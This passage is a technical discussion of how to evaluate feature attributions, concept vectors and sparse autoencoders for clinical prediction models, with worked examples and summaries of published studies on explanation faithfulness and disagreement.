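In the earlier logistic regression, the woman's lactate has an attribution of 0.66, or 0.3 for each mmol/L above the baseline. Lowering it from 4.2 to 3.2 should therefore lower the log-odds by 0.3, and it does. Now suppose a decision tree gives lactate the same 0.66, but in a single jump at 3.5. The same change then lowers the log-odds by 0.66 instead of the expected 0.3, so the squared error is 0.13. Lowering her lactate by only 0.5 has no effect, instead of the expected drop of 0.15, so the squared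 error is 0.02. The error therefore depends on which changes the analyst chooses. Sarpong and Commey point out that adding random noise to every column tests robustness to noise, whereas changing a few columns tests feature removal.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose an alert uses two warning signs, low blood pressure (x₁) and high lactate (x₂). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the alert score is max(x₁, x₂), so either sign alone raises the score to 1. The patient has both signs, and the baseline is 0 for both. The explanation includes only the top-ranked feature, low blood pressure.

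With blood pressure alone, the score is max(1, 0) = 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value. Without blood pressure, the score is max(0, 1) = 1, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is the worst possible value here. The explanation is correct if it means that low blood pressure is enough to set off the alert, but wrong if it means that the alert would stop without it.

If the alert requires both signs, the score is min(x₁, x₂) and the results are reversed. Keeping only blood pressure gives a score of 0, so sufficiency is 1, the worst value. Removing blood pressure also gives a score of 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best value.

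Infidelity gives a different answer again, and it depends on which signs the analyst removes. If the analyst removes only one sign at a time, the first alert's score never changes. Attributions of 0 and 0 then have an infidelity of 0, the best possible, even though the alert is on, while the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.25. If the analyst removes the first sign, the second sign or both, each equally often, the infidelity is 0.17 for the Shapley values and 0.33 for the zeros. The lowest infidelity is then 0.11, for attributions of one third each.

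Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study conflicts like these in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They constructed a model with four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 for the explained case, then compared three attributions. They calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two highest-ranked features.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
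|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best by one criterion. The first row gives the exact drop from removing each feature alone. But the features interact in the model, so removing some other pair has a larger effect than removing the two features with the largest individual effects.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features doesn't specify what the claim is. The evaluator has to decide which altered records to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The researchers rewrote eight published criteria in these terms and found that the criteria differed on all three choices.

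They also consider whether the criteria might be imperfect measurements of the same quantity, in which case more careful measurement would bring them closer together. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree for the alert, whose scores are exact.

One case study concerns the letters American lenders must send to explain a refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a letter with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4.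 If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

The same could happen with a mistyped creatinine in a hospital alert that lists only two reasons. If doctors use the list to find errors, the effect of correcting a value matters more than its share of the score. But this measure also fails when either of two problems is enough to cause the penalty, because correcting only one leaves the score unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle how to treat such interactions.

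### What removal does to a health record

All these criteria require removing features, and the resulting record may describe a patient who could not exist. Suppose the woman's arterial pressure of 55, taken at 1:10, ranks first. Staff started noradrenaline five minutes later. The table shows three ways to remove the measurement, assuming a training median of 78.

| Replacement | What the altered record shows | What the test removes |
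|---|---|---|
| Event deleted | No measurement at 1:10, then noradrenaline | The low value and the fact that staff measured it |
| Training median | A pressure of 78, then noradrenaline | Only the low value |
| Her nearest other result | A pressure of 62, then noradrenaline | Only the fall from 62 to 55 |

Replacing the blood pressure with the median produces the least realistic record, because doctors rarely give noradrenaline to a patient with normal pressure. Deleting the event leaves a gap, which is less unusual. Using the nearest result produces a realistic record, but the pressure is still low.

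Removing more values makes a record less realistic. For example, if an analyst deletes all four blood pressure readings for a patient on noradrenaline, the record shows a patient on the drug with no blood pressure measurements. If the predicted risk then falls, the analyst can't tell whether the model relied on the readings or is responding unpredictably to a record unlike any in its training data. Related values should also stay consistent. Because eGFR is calculated from creatinine, an analyst who replaces the creatinine value should also recalculate any eGFR in the row, or remove both columns.

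Replacing a value with the nearest result also needs rules for special cases. The woman has only one creatinine result, so it has no nearest result to replace it. She has two lactate results, 4.2 and 2.6, and each is the nearest to the other. If both rank near the top, replacing them would reverse their order, and the test would remove only the improvement in her lactate.

The choice of replacement for removed values can change which attribution method ranks first, as it did in the comparison by Yeo and colleagues. An analyst who reports only one AOPC should therefore say which replacement they used, though running all three versions is better.

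### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution to the problem of unrealistic inputs in 2019. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), was first tested on images:

1. The analyst computes attributions for every case in the training and test data.
2. The program removes the highest-ranked features from each case, for example the top 10%.
3. The analyst trains a new model on the altered training data and measures its accuracy on the altered test data.
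4. The analyst repeats the procedure with randomly chosen features.

If an attribution method is good, removing its top-ranked features should reduce accuracy much more than removing random ones. The new model was trained on data with similar gaps, so the loss is less likely to come from unfamiliar inputs. In a companion test, the new model receives only the top-ranked features and should still predict well.

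ROAR requires retraining the model many times, which is slow for an image network. XGBoost can often train on a table in minutes, so ROAR is easier to run on clinical tables. Its scores are harder to interpret, though, because columns often duplicate each other's information. Suppose the original model uses creatinine and ignores eGFR. A faithful attribution ranks creatinine first, so ROAR removes it and retrains the model. The new model learns to use eGFR and predicts almost as well, so the attribution gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much unique information the removed features held, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them.

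The positions of the gaps can also reveal the outcome. In an extreme case, an attribution method ranks lactate first for every patient who died and heart rate first for every survivor. In the companion test, the new model then receives only lactate for patients who died and only heart rate for survivors. It can predict the outcome perfectly by checking which cell is filled, without using either value. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out that retraining can give a good score to a method that encodes the outcome this way. They instead train one substitute model on cases with random gaps and use it to evaluate every attribution method, so the model can't learn any one method's pattern of gaps.

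In a health record, the analyst has to distinguish values removed to check an attribution from values missing because nobody ordered the test. Jethani and colleagues mark removed features with a value that never occurs in the data. A clinical table therefore needs one code for "removed" and another for "not measured".

Even with these precautions, the predictions in the test come from a different model than the one the hospital uses. This matters little to a researcher comparing attribution methods, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular model relies on needs tests on that model.

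### Randomising what the model has learned

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simpler check for image networks in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and recomputed the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp outlines of objects, failed this check. In a second version, they trained the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the heatmap.

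The weight test works on any neural network, including one trained on tabular data. Gradient-boosted trees have no layers of weights, so an analyst can instead shuffle the trees' leaf values or retrain the model on shuffled outcomes. If lactate still has by far the largest average attribution in a model trained on shuffled death labels, the attributions probably reflect something about the data rather than what the model learned.

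The result for a single patient can be misleading in this test, because integrated gradients depends on each column's distance from the baseline. Suppose a patient's lactate is 3 standard deviations above the mean and her heart rate is 0.2 standard deviations above. With random weights of similar size, lactate will usually get the larger attribution, which is correct because it has more influence on the random model's score for her. Averaging absolute attributions over many patients mostly removes this effect, because standardised columns tend to vary by similar amounts.

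Passing is only a minimum requirement because, as Sarpong and Commey stress, a method can pass both versions of the test and still give users no useful information. Their summary of published results lists integrated gradients as passing both, but leaves the entries for SHAP and LIME blank, which implies neither a pass nor a failure.

Researchers developed a more demanding test for text models. The analyst plants a shortcut in the training data, confirms that the model uses it, and checks whether the attribution ranks it near the top. In a clinical table, the shortcut could be a meaningless code that matches the outcome for most training patients. If shuffling the code makes the model's predictions much worse, the model relies on it, and a faithful attribution should rank it near the top. The analyst can therefore check the attribution against a known answer, which is almost never possible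 with real records. However, the result applies to a model with one strong, artificial signal, and real faults may be spread over many correlated columns.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An attribution usually explains one class, such as "will die", and ranks the features that support that class above those that oppose it. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all work this way, and Jethani and colleagues call such methods class-dependent. A user who sees only the top-ranked features sees one-sided evidence, which can make the class seem more likely than the model predicts.

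Suppose a model starts from log-odds of death of −0.6 for every patient. One patient's high lactate adds 0.9, noradrenaline adds 0.7 and a normal creatinine subtracts 0.9. The total is 0.1, a risk of 52%, so the predicted class is death. A display of the two features most in favour of death shows lactate and noradrenaline. With only those two contributions, the log-odds would be 1.0 and the risk 73%. A display that ranked contributions by absolute size would put creatinine level with lactate at the top.

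Jethani and colleagues give a similar example from a hospital letter, which says that the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", a 55% chance of readmission might look like 80%.

A more serious problem arises when researchers evaluate attribution methods using the patient's true outcome as the class to explain, because the selection of features then depends on that outcome. Jethani and colleagues proved that the top features can then predict the outcome better than the complete record does, which makes the method look better than it is. They call this label leakage. It is different from data leakage, in which the model's inputs reveal the outcome.

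In three clinical datasets of electrocardiograms, retinal photographs, and MIMIC-IV discharge letters, many class-dependent methods seemed to predict the true outcome better with part of the input than with all of it. Either leakage of the true outcome or an imperfect substitute model could have caused this. To distinguish between them, the researchers tested SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, two methods that can't leak the true outcome on average. These exceeded the full-input result only occasionally and by less, so leakage is the more likely explanation for most of the excess.

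If the method explains the predicted class instead, it can't leak the true outcome on average, because the prediction is computed only from the input. But it can still reveal the predicted class and exaggerate its probability, as in the lactate example. Jethani and colleagues proved that this can happen but didn't measure how often it does.

SHAP-KL reduces the exaggeration by valuing a set of features according to how closely it reproduces the probabilities of all classes. When the other methods explained the predicted class, methods of this type scored best on the electrocardiograms and retinal photographs, but LIME and a version of SHAP scored best on the letters.

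None of the experiments used tabular data. The proofs don't depend on the data type, so leakage can occur in tables too, but the experiments don't show how large it would be there.

### Evidence from tables

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) made disagreement between attribution methods a research topic of its own. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. The paper defines six measures of agreement based on these concerns.

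The study used data on criminal defendants and loan applicants, not patients. For a neural network that used seven features of each defendant, it compared all 15 pairs of six attribution methods. In 10 pairs, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

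Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed well with a smoothed version of themselves, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. In a logistic regression with a weight of 0.3 for lactate, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to lactate is always 0.3, but integrated gradients gives 0 for a patient whose lactate equals the baseline. Both values are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of changing lactate, while integrated gradients measures how much this patient's lactate contributed relative to the baseline.

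Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Faithfulness metrics also conflict on tabular data, although they are meant to offer a better way to choose between attributions. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 public datasets, with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time with its mean and uses the change in the prediction as that column's attribution.

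The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with how much the prediction changes when features are altered, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by predictive performance. For cases that all three models classified correctly, the group averages were 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. They suspect that feature ablation scored so well because the metric alters features in much the same way. If so, its high scores mostly reflect the similarity between the two calculations.

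They also used selectivity, which removes features in ranked order, as a deletion curve does. The three methods were almost tied on this metric. In one typical group, LIME averaged 0.495, KernelSHAP 0.500 and feature ablation 0.488, where lower is better. Selectivity alone would therefore give a user little reason to prefer any of the three, even though the faithfulness estimate alone would lead them to reject LIME.

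LIME was the most stable method when the researchers altered the inputs slightly, and KernelSHAP was usually the least stable. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a program that gave every patient the same explanation would be perfectly stable. Part of KernelSHAP's instability may also be sampling error, because it used 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets averaged 93 features and one had 1,776.

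Pereira and colleagues found no clear link between correct predictions and better explanations. An attribution can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong prediction, and developers need such a description to find the cause of an error.

### Disagreement in Australian hospital records

Two studies of Australian hospital data show how much explanations can differ for real patients. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network on two tasks, predicting whether an adult on a ward would trigger an emergency alert within eight hours and predicting whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained XGBoost with SHAP, and the neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a method from image research that traces a prediction back through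 the network's layers.

| | Ward alerts | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 84% | 55% |
| Same top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |

For the ward patients, the methods gave the same top three features in under 3% of cases, so a display showing three reasons would almost always depend on the method and model behind it, while one showing a single reason would look fairly consistent. The 84% figure needs some caution because the researchers report 82% when variants of the same vital sign, such as its minimum, also count as a match, and a looser rule should not lower agreement.

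Explanations of different models can disagree and still be correct. XGBoost may rely on oxygen saturation while a neural network relies on breathing rate, and two conflicting explanations would then both be right. Brankovic and colleagues argue that disagreement means at least some explanations are incorrect, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the explanations described different models. They also note that vital signs depend on one another, so different lists of vital signs can describe the same kind of deterioration.

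The companion study, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), has the same limitation. It compared the overall rankings from SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and logistic regression coefficients, and found poor to moderate agreement. It also compared these rankings with predictors of readmission suggested by senior health administrators. The five largest logistic regression coefficients included only one of the suggested predictors, whereas SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition each had at least three in their top five.

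The coefficients are still faithful to the logistic regression, because they are the exact weights it uses. Agreement with the administrators' list measures how plausible they are.

The ward data also included what later triggered each alert, such as low blood pressure. Brankovic and colleagues treated this trigger as the correct answer and checked how often the top feature matched it, using only alerts the models had predicted correctly.

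| Explanation | Match | Cases with an administrative feature on top | Match without those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75–80% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 75–80% |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 75–80% |

The administrative feature was typically the patient's length of stay, which can't trigger an alert. Once the researchers left these cases out, the large differences disappeared. They conclude that the explanations are potentially reliable enough to act on. But the recorded trigger shows what happened to the patient, which may differ from what the model used to predict it. If XGBoost does rely on length of stay for more than a third of these patients, the explanation that matches the triggers least could be the most faithful of the three. An analyst could test this by replacing the length of stay in those records and checking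 whether the predicted risk falls.

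## Finding clinical concepts inside record models

An attribution may rank noradrenaline, lactate and arterial pressure highest for the woman with pneumonia, but it can't show whether the model has combined them into anything like shock. A neural network computes thousands of activations between the record and the prediction, and a pattern such as shock might appear among them. Concept vectors test for a concept the researcher names in advance, while a sparse autoencoder extracts recurring patterns for the researcher to name afterwards. Neither method works on XGBoost, because decision trees have no activations.

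### Building a concept vector

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, for image networks in 2018. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, set out the calculation, which would run as follows for shock:

1. The analyst collects patients with shock and patients without it.
2. The network processes their records, and the analyst saves the activations, a, from one layer.
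3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. Its weights form the concept vector v, which points towards the activations of patients with shock.
4. For each patient under study, the program calculates how fast the score changes as the activations move in the direction of v.
5. The analyst repeats the calculation with random vectors and compares the results.

The fourth step is a directional derivative:

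S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and ∇h(a) lists how sensitive the score is to each activation. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the sensitivities for the woman are 0.5 and −0.2. Then S = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so a step of 0.1 towards "shock" would raise her log-odds of death by about 0.028.

The TCAV score is the share of patients in a class for whom S is positive. If S is positive for 150 of 200 patients who died, the score is 0.75. The score does not reflect the size of the effect, so a concept that barely changes any prediction can still score 1.

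A high score can arise by chance. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a logistic regression, for example, the model's sensitivity to a given vector is the same for every patient. Practically any vector then scores either 0 or 1, and about half of random vectors score 1. The analyst therefore builds several vectors for the concept from different samples and tests whether their scores differ from those of random vectors.

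### Concepts that develop over time

A photograph produces one set of activations per layer, but a patient's record produces a new set every hour, so the analyst has to decide at which hours the concept is present. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) worked out how to do this for a recurrent network that predicted acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The network read hourly MIMIC-III data with 70,770 inputs and had an AUC of 0.798.

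For each concept, the researchers chose a time window and tried building the vector in three ways: from the activations at the end of the window, from the activations at every hour in it, or from the change in activations between its start and end. The table shows the controls they chose.

| Concept | Patients with the concept | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, then injury of stage 2 | No injury and at least one normal creatinine |
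| NSAIDs | Normal function, then an NSAID, then injury | Normal function, then injury without an NSAID |
| Antibiotics | As for NSAIDs, with any of 18 antimicrobial drugs | As for NSAIDs, without those drugs |
| Sex | Women who developed kidney injury | Men who developed kidney injury |

NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen, can harm the kidneys. Both groups in that row develop kidney injury, so the classifier can't separate them just by detecting the injury. Mincu and colleagues also matched patients and controls on characteristics such as age, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and death in hospital.

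They measured separately whether a concept was present and whether it influenced the prediction, since a network can represent something without using it. To measure presence at hour t, they compared the direction in which the activations had moved over the previous 24 hours with the concept vector:

presence(t) = (aₜ − aₜ₋₂₄) · v / ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₂₄‖

The result is 1 if the activations moved exactly in the direction of the concept and −1 if they moved in the opposite direction. For influence, S was calculated at each hour.

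They first tested this on 10,000 artificial series with two concepts, each of which affected five of the ten variables and determined its own label. For the second label, the first concept's influence stayed close to zero, as it should, while the second concept's did not. This was an easy test, though, because the two concepts shared no variables.

On the real records, the kidney injury concept raised the predicted risk at every time point examined. Mincu and colleagues had included this concept as a check because it is almost the same as the outcome the network predicts. The NSAID vector separated patients from controls better than chance, but less well than the kidney injury vector did, and it had little influence on the predicted risk. They couldn't tell whether the vector represented the drugs poorly or the network made little use of them.

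The antibiotics vector influenced the predictions. Its AUC was 0.69 to 0.73, depending on the layer, and its accuracy was only 61% to 65%, although a permutation test easily ruled out chance. The researchers used antibiotics as a stand-in for bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis and kidney injury. But some antibiotics, such as vancomycin, can themselves damage the kidneys, so a positive influence doesn't establish that the network has recognized an infection.

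No vector for sex performed better than chance. Sex wasn't an input, so this tested whether the network had inferred it from other data. Feature attribution can't test that directly. Mincu and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

For comparison, Mincu and colleagues also ranked single inputs by two attribution methods. The two lists shared little beyond kidney function tests, and one ranked the use of a warming blanket first. A concept such as infection may be easier for a doctor to interpret, but the doctor has to define it first, and an analyst could keep adjusting the definition until a significant vector appears. They acknowledge this risk of confirmation bias.

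The influence measure also depends on how certain the prediction is. The researchers calculated it for the predicted probability, which changes little when it is already near 0% or 100%. The same effect on the log-odds gives an influence about 25 times smaller at a risk of 99% than at 50%, so a concept could look unimportant for the sickest patients for this reason alone.

### What a concept vector represents

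Nicolson and colleagues studied three properties of concept vectors that can mislead users. Their experiments used photographs, skin lesion images and artificial images, but all three properties also matter for health records.

A vector from one layer may have no equivalent in the next. To be consistent, a step along the first vector would have to produce the same step along the second for every input:

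f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Here f computes the later layer's activations, a₂, from the earlier layer's, a₁. Suppose f sets negative values to zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 changes nothing, so no single v₂ can match both cases. A concept may therefore seem to matter in one layer but not in another. Nicolson and colleagues recommend building vectors in several layers, as Mincu and colleagues did.

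Concept vectors can also be entangled, meaning that the vector for one concept also separates examples of another. In intensive care, a vector for shock would probably also separate patients who receive noradrenaline from those who don't. Its influence would then include the effect of the drug. A developer who tried to suppress one concept during training might also weaken the other. Comparing the vectors of related concepts can reveal the overlap.

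A concept vector's meaning also depends on the controls, which are the examples without the concept. In a skin cancer example, changing the controls substantially changed what the vector meant. If Mincu and colleagues had used patients with healthy kidneys as controls for NSAIDs, the vector would probably have represented kidney injury more than the drugs.

The third property is dependence on position. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. In a health record, the counterpart of position is time. A vector built from the 24 hours before kidney injury might represent "shortly before kidney injury" and fail to detect the same process earlier in the stay.

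Mincu and colleagues found signs of this in their kidney injury vectors, which were accurate at the hours used to build them but less accurate for the same kind of patient at other hours, especially when they were built only from the end of the window or from the change across it. Vectors built from every hour in the window worked best. An analyst could test for dependence on time by building one vector from early examples and another from late ones, then checking whether each works on the other group.

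### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors can reveal only concepts that someone has chosen to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of units and rewrites each set of activations using only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applies this technique to FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that generates future events in a patient's record. Each event is a code, such as "troponin, highest fifth", which each layer represents as a list h of 384 numbers.

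The autoencoder has two parts:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc, K)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to give each unit a value. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder computes ĥ, an approximation of h, from the remaining values, and training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

If K were 2 and the encoder gave four units the values 0.2, 3.1, 0.1 and 1.4, only the second and fourth would stay active. The decoder would then output 3.1 times the second unit's direction plus 1.4 times the fourth's, plus a constant. Sainsbury and colleagues used 3,072 units and allowed 16 to be active at a time. They looked at the events for which a unit was active to find out what it represents.

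They trained a separate autoencoder at each of ten points in the network, from the input to the final layer. The table compares the input with layer 6 on INSPECT's outpatient records.

| | Input | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Units active for only one code | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of codes per unit | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Units confined to one category, such as laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Many units near the input detect a single code, and deeper units combine many. One unit in layer 6 of the intensive-care model was active for benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. Another unit, the strongest single predictor of death, responded most to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also to high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement.

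Sainsbury and colleagues chose these examples because each unit stayed largely within one category, so they may be clearer than most. The number of codes is weak evidence that a unit represents a concept, since a unit that mixed unrelated codes would have just as high a count. At least 92% of the units in layer 6 drew more than half of their activity from one category, but a category can be as broad as "laboratory tests".

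### What the units leave out

The autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly. At layer 6 it captured 85% of their variance on INSPECT and 90% on MIMIC-IV. To test whether the missing variance mattered, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over a patient's events and used logistic regression to predict death from the averages. They repeated the prediction with averages of the original activations, which they call dense because nearly all of their values are nonzero, and with a count of each code.

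| Data used | Sparse units | Dense activations | Counts of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, first year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The numbers are AUCs. On eICU the units lost almost nothing. On MIMIC-IV they did worse than counting codes, which requires no neural network. The INSPECT result is in the same direction but is based on only 41 deaths. Someone who studies only the units could therefore miss much of FlatASCEND's information about a patient's risk.

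The result reversed with complete hospital stays, where the units had an AUC of 0.998 on eICU, against 0.967 for the dense activations. But a complete stay can include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, which reveal the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues recognize this as data leakage and treat the 48-hour results as the fair comparison.

The units also predicted length of stay from complete records poorly. On INSPECT their R² was 0.133, compared with 0.673 for dense activations. The researchers suggest that keeping only the largest values preserves clear events, such as a high troponin, but discards small differences in amount. But allowing 128 active units instead of 16 lowered the R² to −0.152, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Discarding less information should have helped, so the regression may have overfitted the larger number of active units.

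### Switching units off

A unit that is active for high troponin may still have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Sainsbury and colleagues used warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and raises a laboratory value called the INR. FlatASCEND generates higher INR values after warfarin than without it. If certain units produce this difference, switching them off should make it smaller.

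Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's version would also introduce its reconstruction error. The researchers avoided this by adding only the change caused by switching off the units:

h′ = h + W_dec(z ⊙ m) − W_dec z

The mask m is 0 for units to switch off and 1 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the mask switches nothing off, h′ equals h exactly. This reduced the noise about 86-fold.

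Units associated with high INR values were compared with random sets containing the same number of units. A negative number means the effect of warfarin became smaller, as expected.

| Experiment | Selected units | Average of random sets | Range of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full replacement | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, change only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
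| Layer 9, change only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled reduction | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

None of the four results was significant. Sainsbury and colleagues point out that the selected units had a larger effect than the random average in three experiments, but in the first of these the effect went in the wrong direction. The test was also unlikely to find a significant effect, because each experiment included only 10 to 20 random sets. With ten sets, even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in eleven.

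### Units that cover several hours

An autoencoder that handles one event at a time is a poor match for a condition like shock, which involves several measurements over several hours. Yeo and colleagues designed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder for this purpose. It works on a 48-hour grid in which a trained model has given each measurement a list of activations, H(t, v), for hour t and variable v. Each of its 1,280 units combines a few variables into one value per hour:

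Aₖ(t) = ReLU( Σᵥ O(t, v) W(k, v) [H(t, v) · dₖ] + bₖ )

O is 1 where a measurement exists and 0 elsewhere, so empty cells contribute nothing. W holds the unit's weight for each variable, with at most five weights above zero, and dₖ is the direction the unit detects in the activations.

Each unit also has up to four time windows, the "islands" of the name:

g(t) = exp( −(t − μ)² / 2σ² )

A window centred on hour 2 (μ = 2) with a width of one hour (σ = 1) gives full weight to hour 2, a weight of 0.61 to hour 3 and 0.14 to hour 4. The program keeps the 128 strongest windows for each patient. The decoder rebuilds the grid from the units inside those windows, using at most three variables per unit.

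A second network then selects the windows that matter for the prediction. Training rewards it when the selected windows alone reproduce the original model's log-odds and when removing them changes the prediction. The original model stays the same.

In the model that predicts death, 479 units were active in more than 1% of patients. One unit combined poor capillary refill (a sign of weak circulation), lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure. The odds of death were 6.6 times higher in patients who activated it. The woman with pneumonia might well activate such a unit. Other units were harder to interpret. A unit for severe acidosis included a type of insulin, perhaps only because many of the patients had diabetes. A unit for stable circulation gave weight to a heart test that none of its example patients had received.

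Yeo and colleagues tested whether the selected units influenced the prediction by setting them to zero in order of importance. Removing the top 26 changed the predicted risk of death by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for 26 chosen at random from the selected units. This is better evidence than the warfarin test, but it concerns the ranking of many units and doesn't confirm what any one of them means.

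The units can also be used to rank individual measurements. AOPC tests this ranking by averaging the change in prediction as the top-ranked measurements are removed. Each cell in the table gives the result for the new autoencoder, then the result for the best competing method.

| Network | Nearest other result | Event deleted | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
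| The same, pretrained | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

The autoencoder leads on four of the five networks only when the test substitutes the nearest result, the comparison Yeo and colleagues emphasize. It leads on two when the test deletes events and on one when it substitutes medians. It does badly on STraTS throughout. The researchers attribute this to STraTS mixing information from different variables, so that a measurement's activations no longer mainly describe that measurement.

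### Labels and written explanations

A language model named each unit from its main variables and from example patients. Four hospital doctors with at least ten years' experience then rated 30 of the names from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, though they often disagreed about individual names. Some of the lowest ratings went to names that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a unit whose variables couldn't distinguish between types of shock.

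The doctors saw the same information as the language model, so their ratings measure how plausibly each name fit the examples. The units also look clinically organised partly because Yeo and colleagues penalised units that combined variables from different organ systems. Without the time windows and this grouping, a measure of how consistently each unit's variables came from one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, while the AOPC hardly changed. A unit made up of kidney variables is therefore weak evidence that the original model organises its information by organ.

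The researchers also had a language model write two explanations for each of 50 patients, one from the selected units and their names and one from the measurements that integrated gradients ranked highest. A second language model compared them. It preferred the unit-based explanations 33 to 15 for reasoning in terms of clinical concepts and 32 to 18 for usefulness in deciding what to do. It was almost evenly split on faithfulness, with 24 ties. The majority view of the four doctors also favoured the unit-based explanations on the first two criteria and was nearly tied on faithfulness.

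When the researchers removed the unit names, the explanations no longer clearly beat those based on single measurements. Much of the advantage therefore came from phrases such as "acute kidney injury with low urine output", which help a language model write a convincing paragraph. Yeo and colleagues argue that the names still depend on the autoencoder, because only shared units can be matched to examples from many patients. They also admit that a language model can write a fluent explanation from almost any input. Neither a doctor nor a second language model can tell from the text alone whether it correctly describes how the original model worked.

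### Do the same units appear again?

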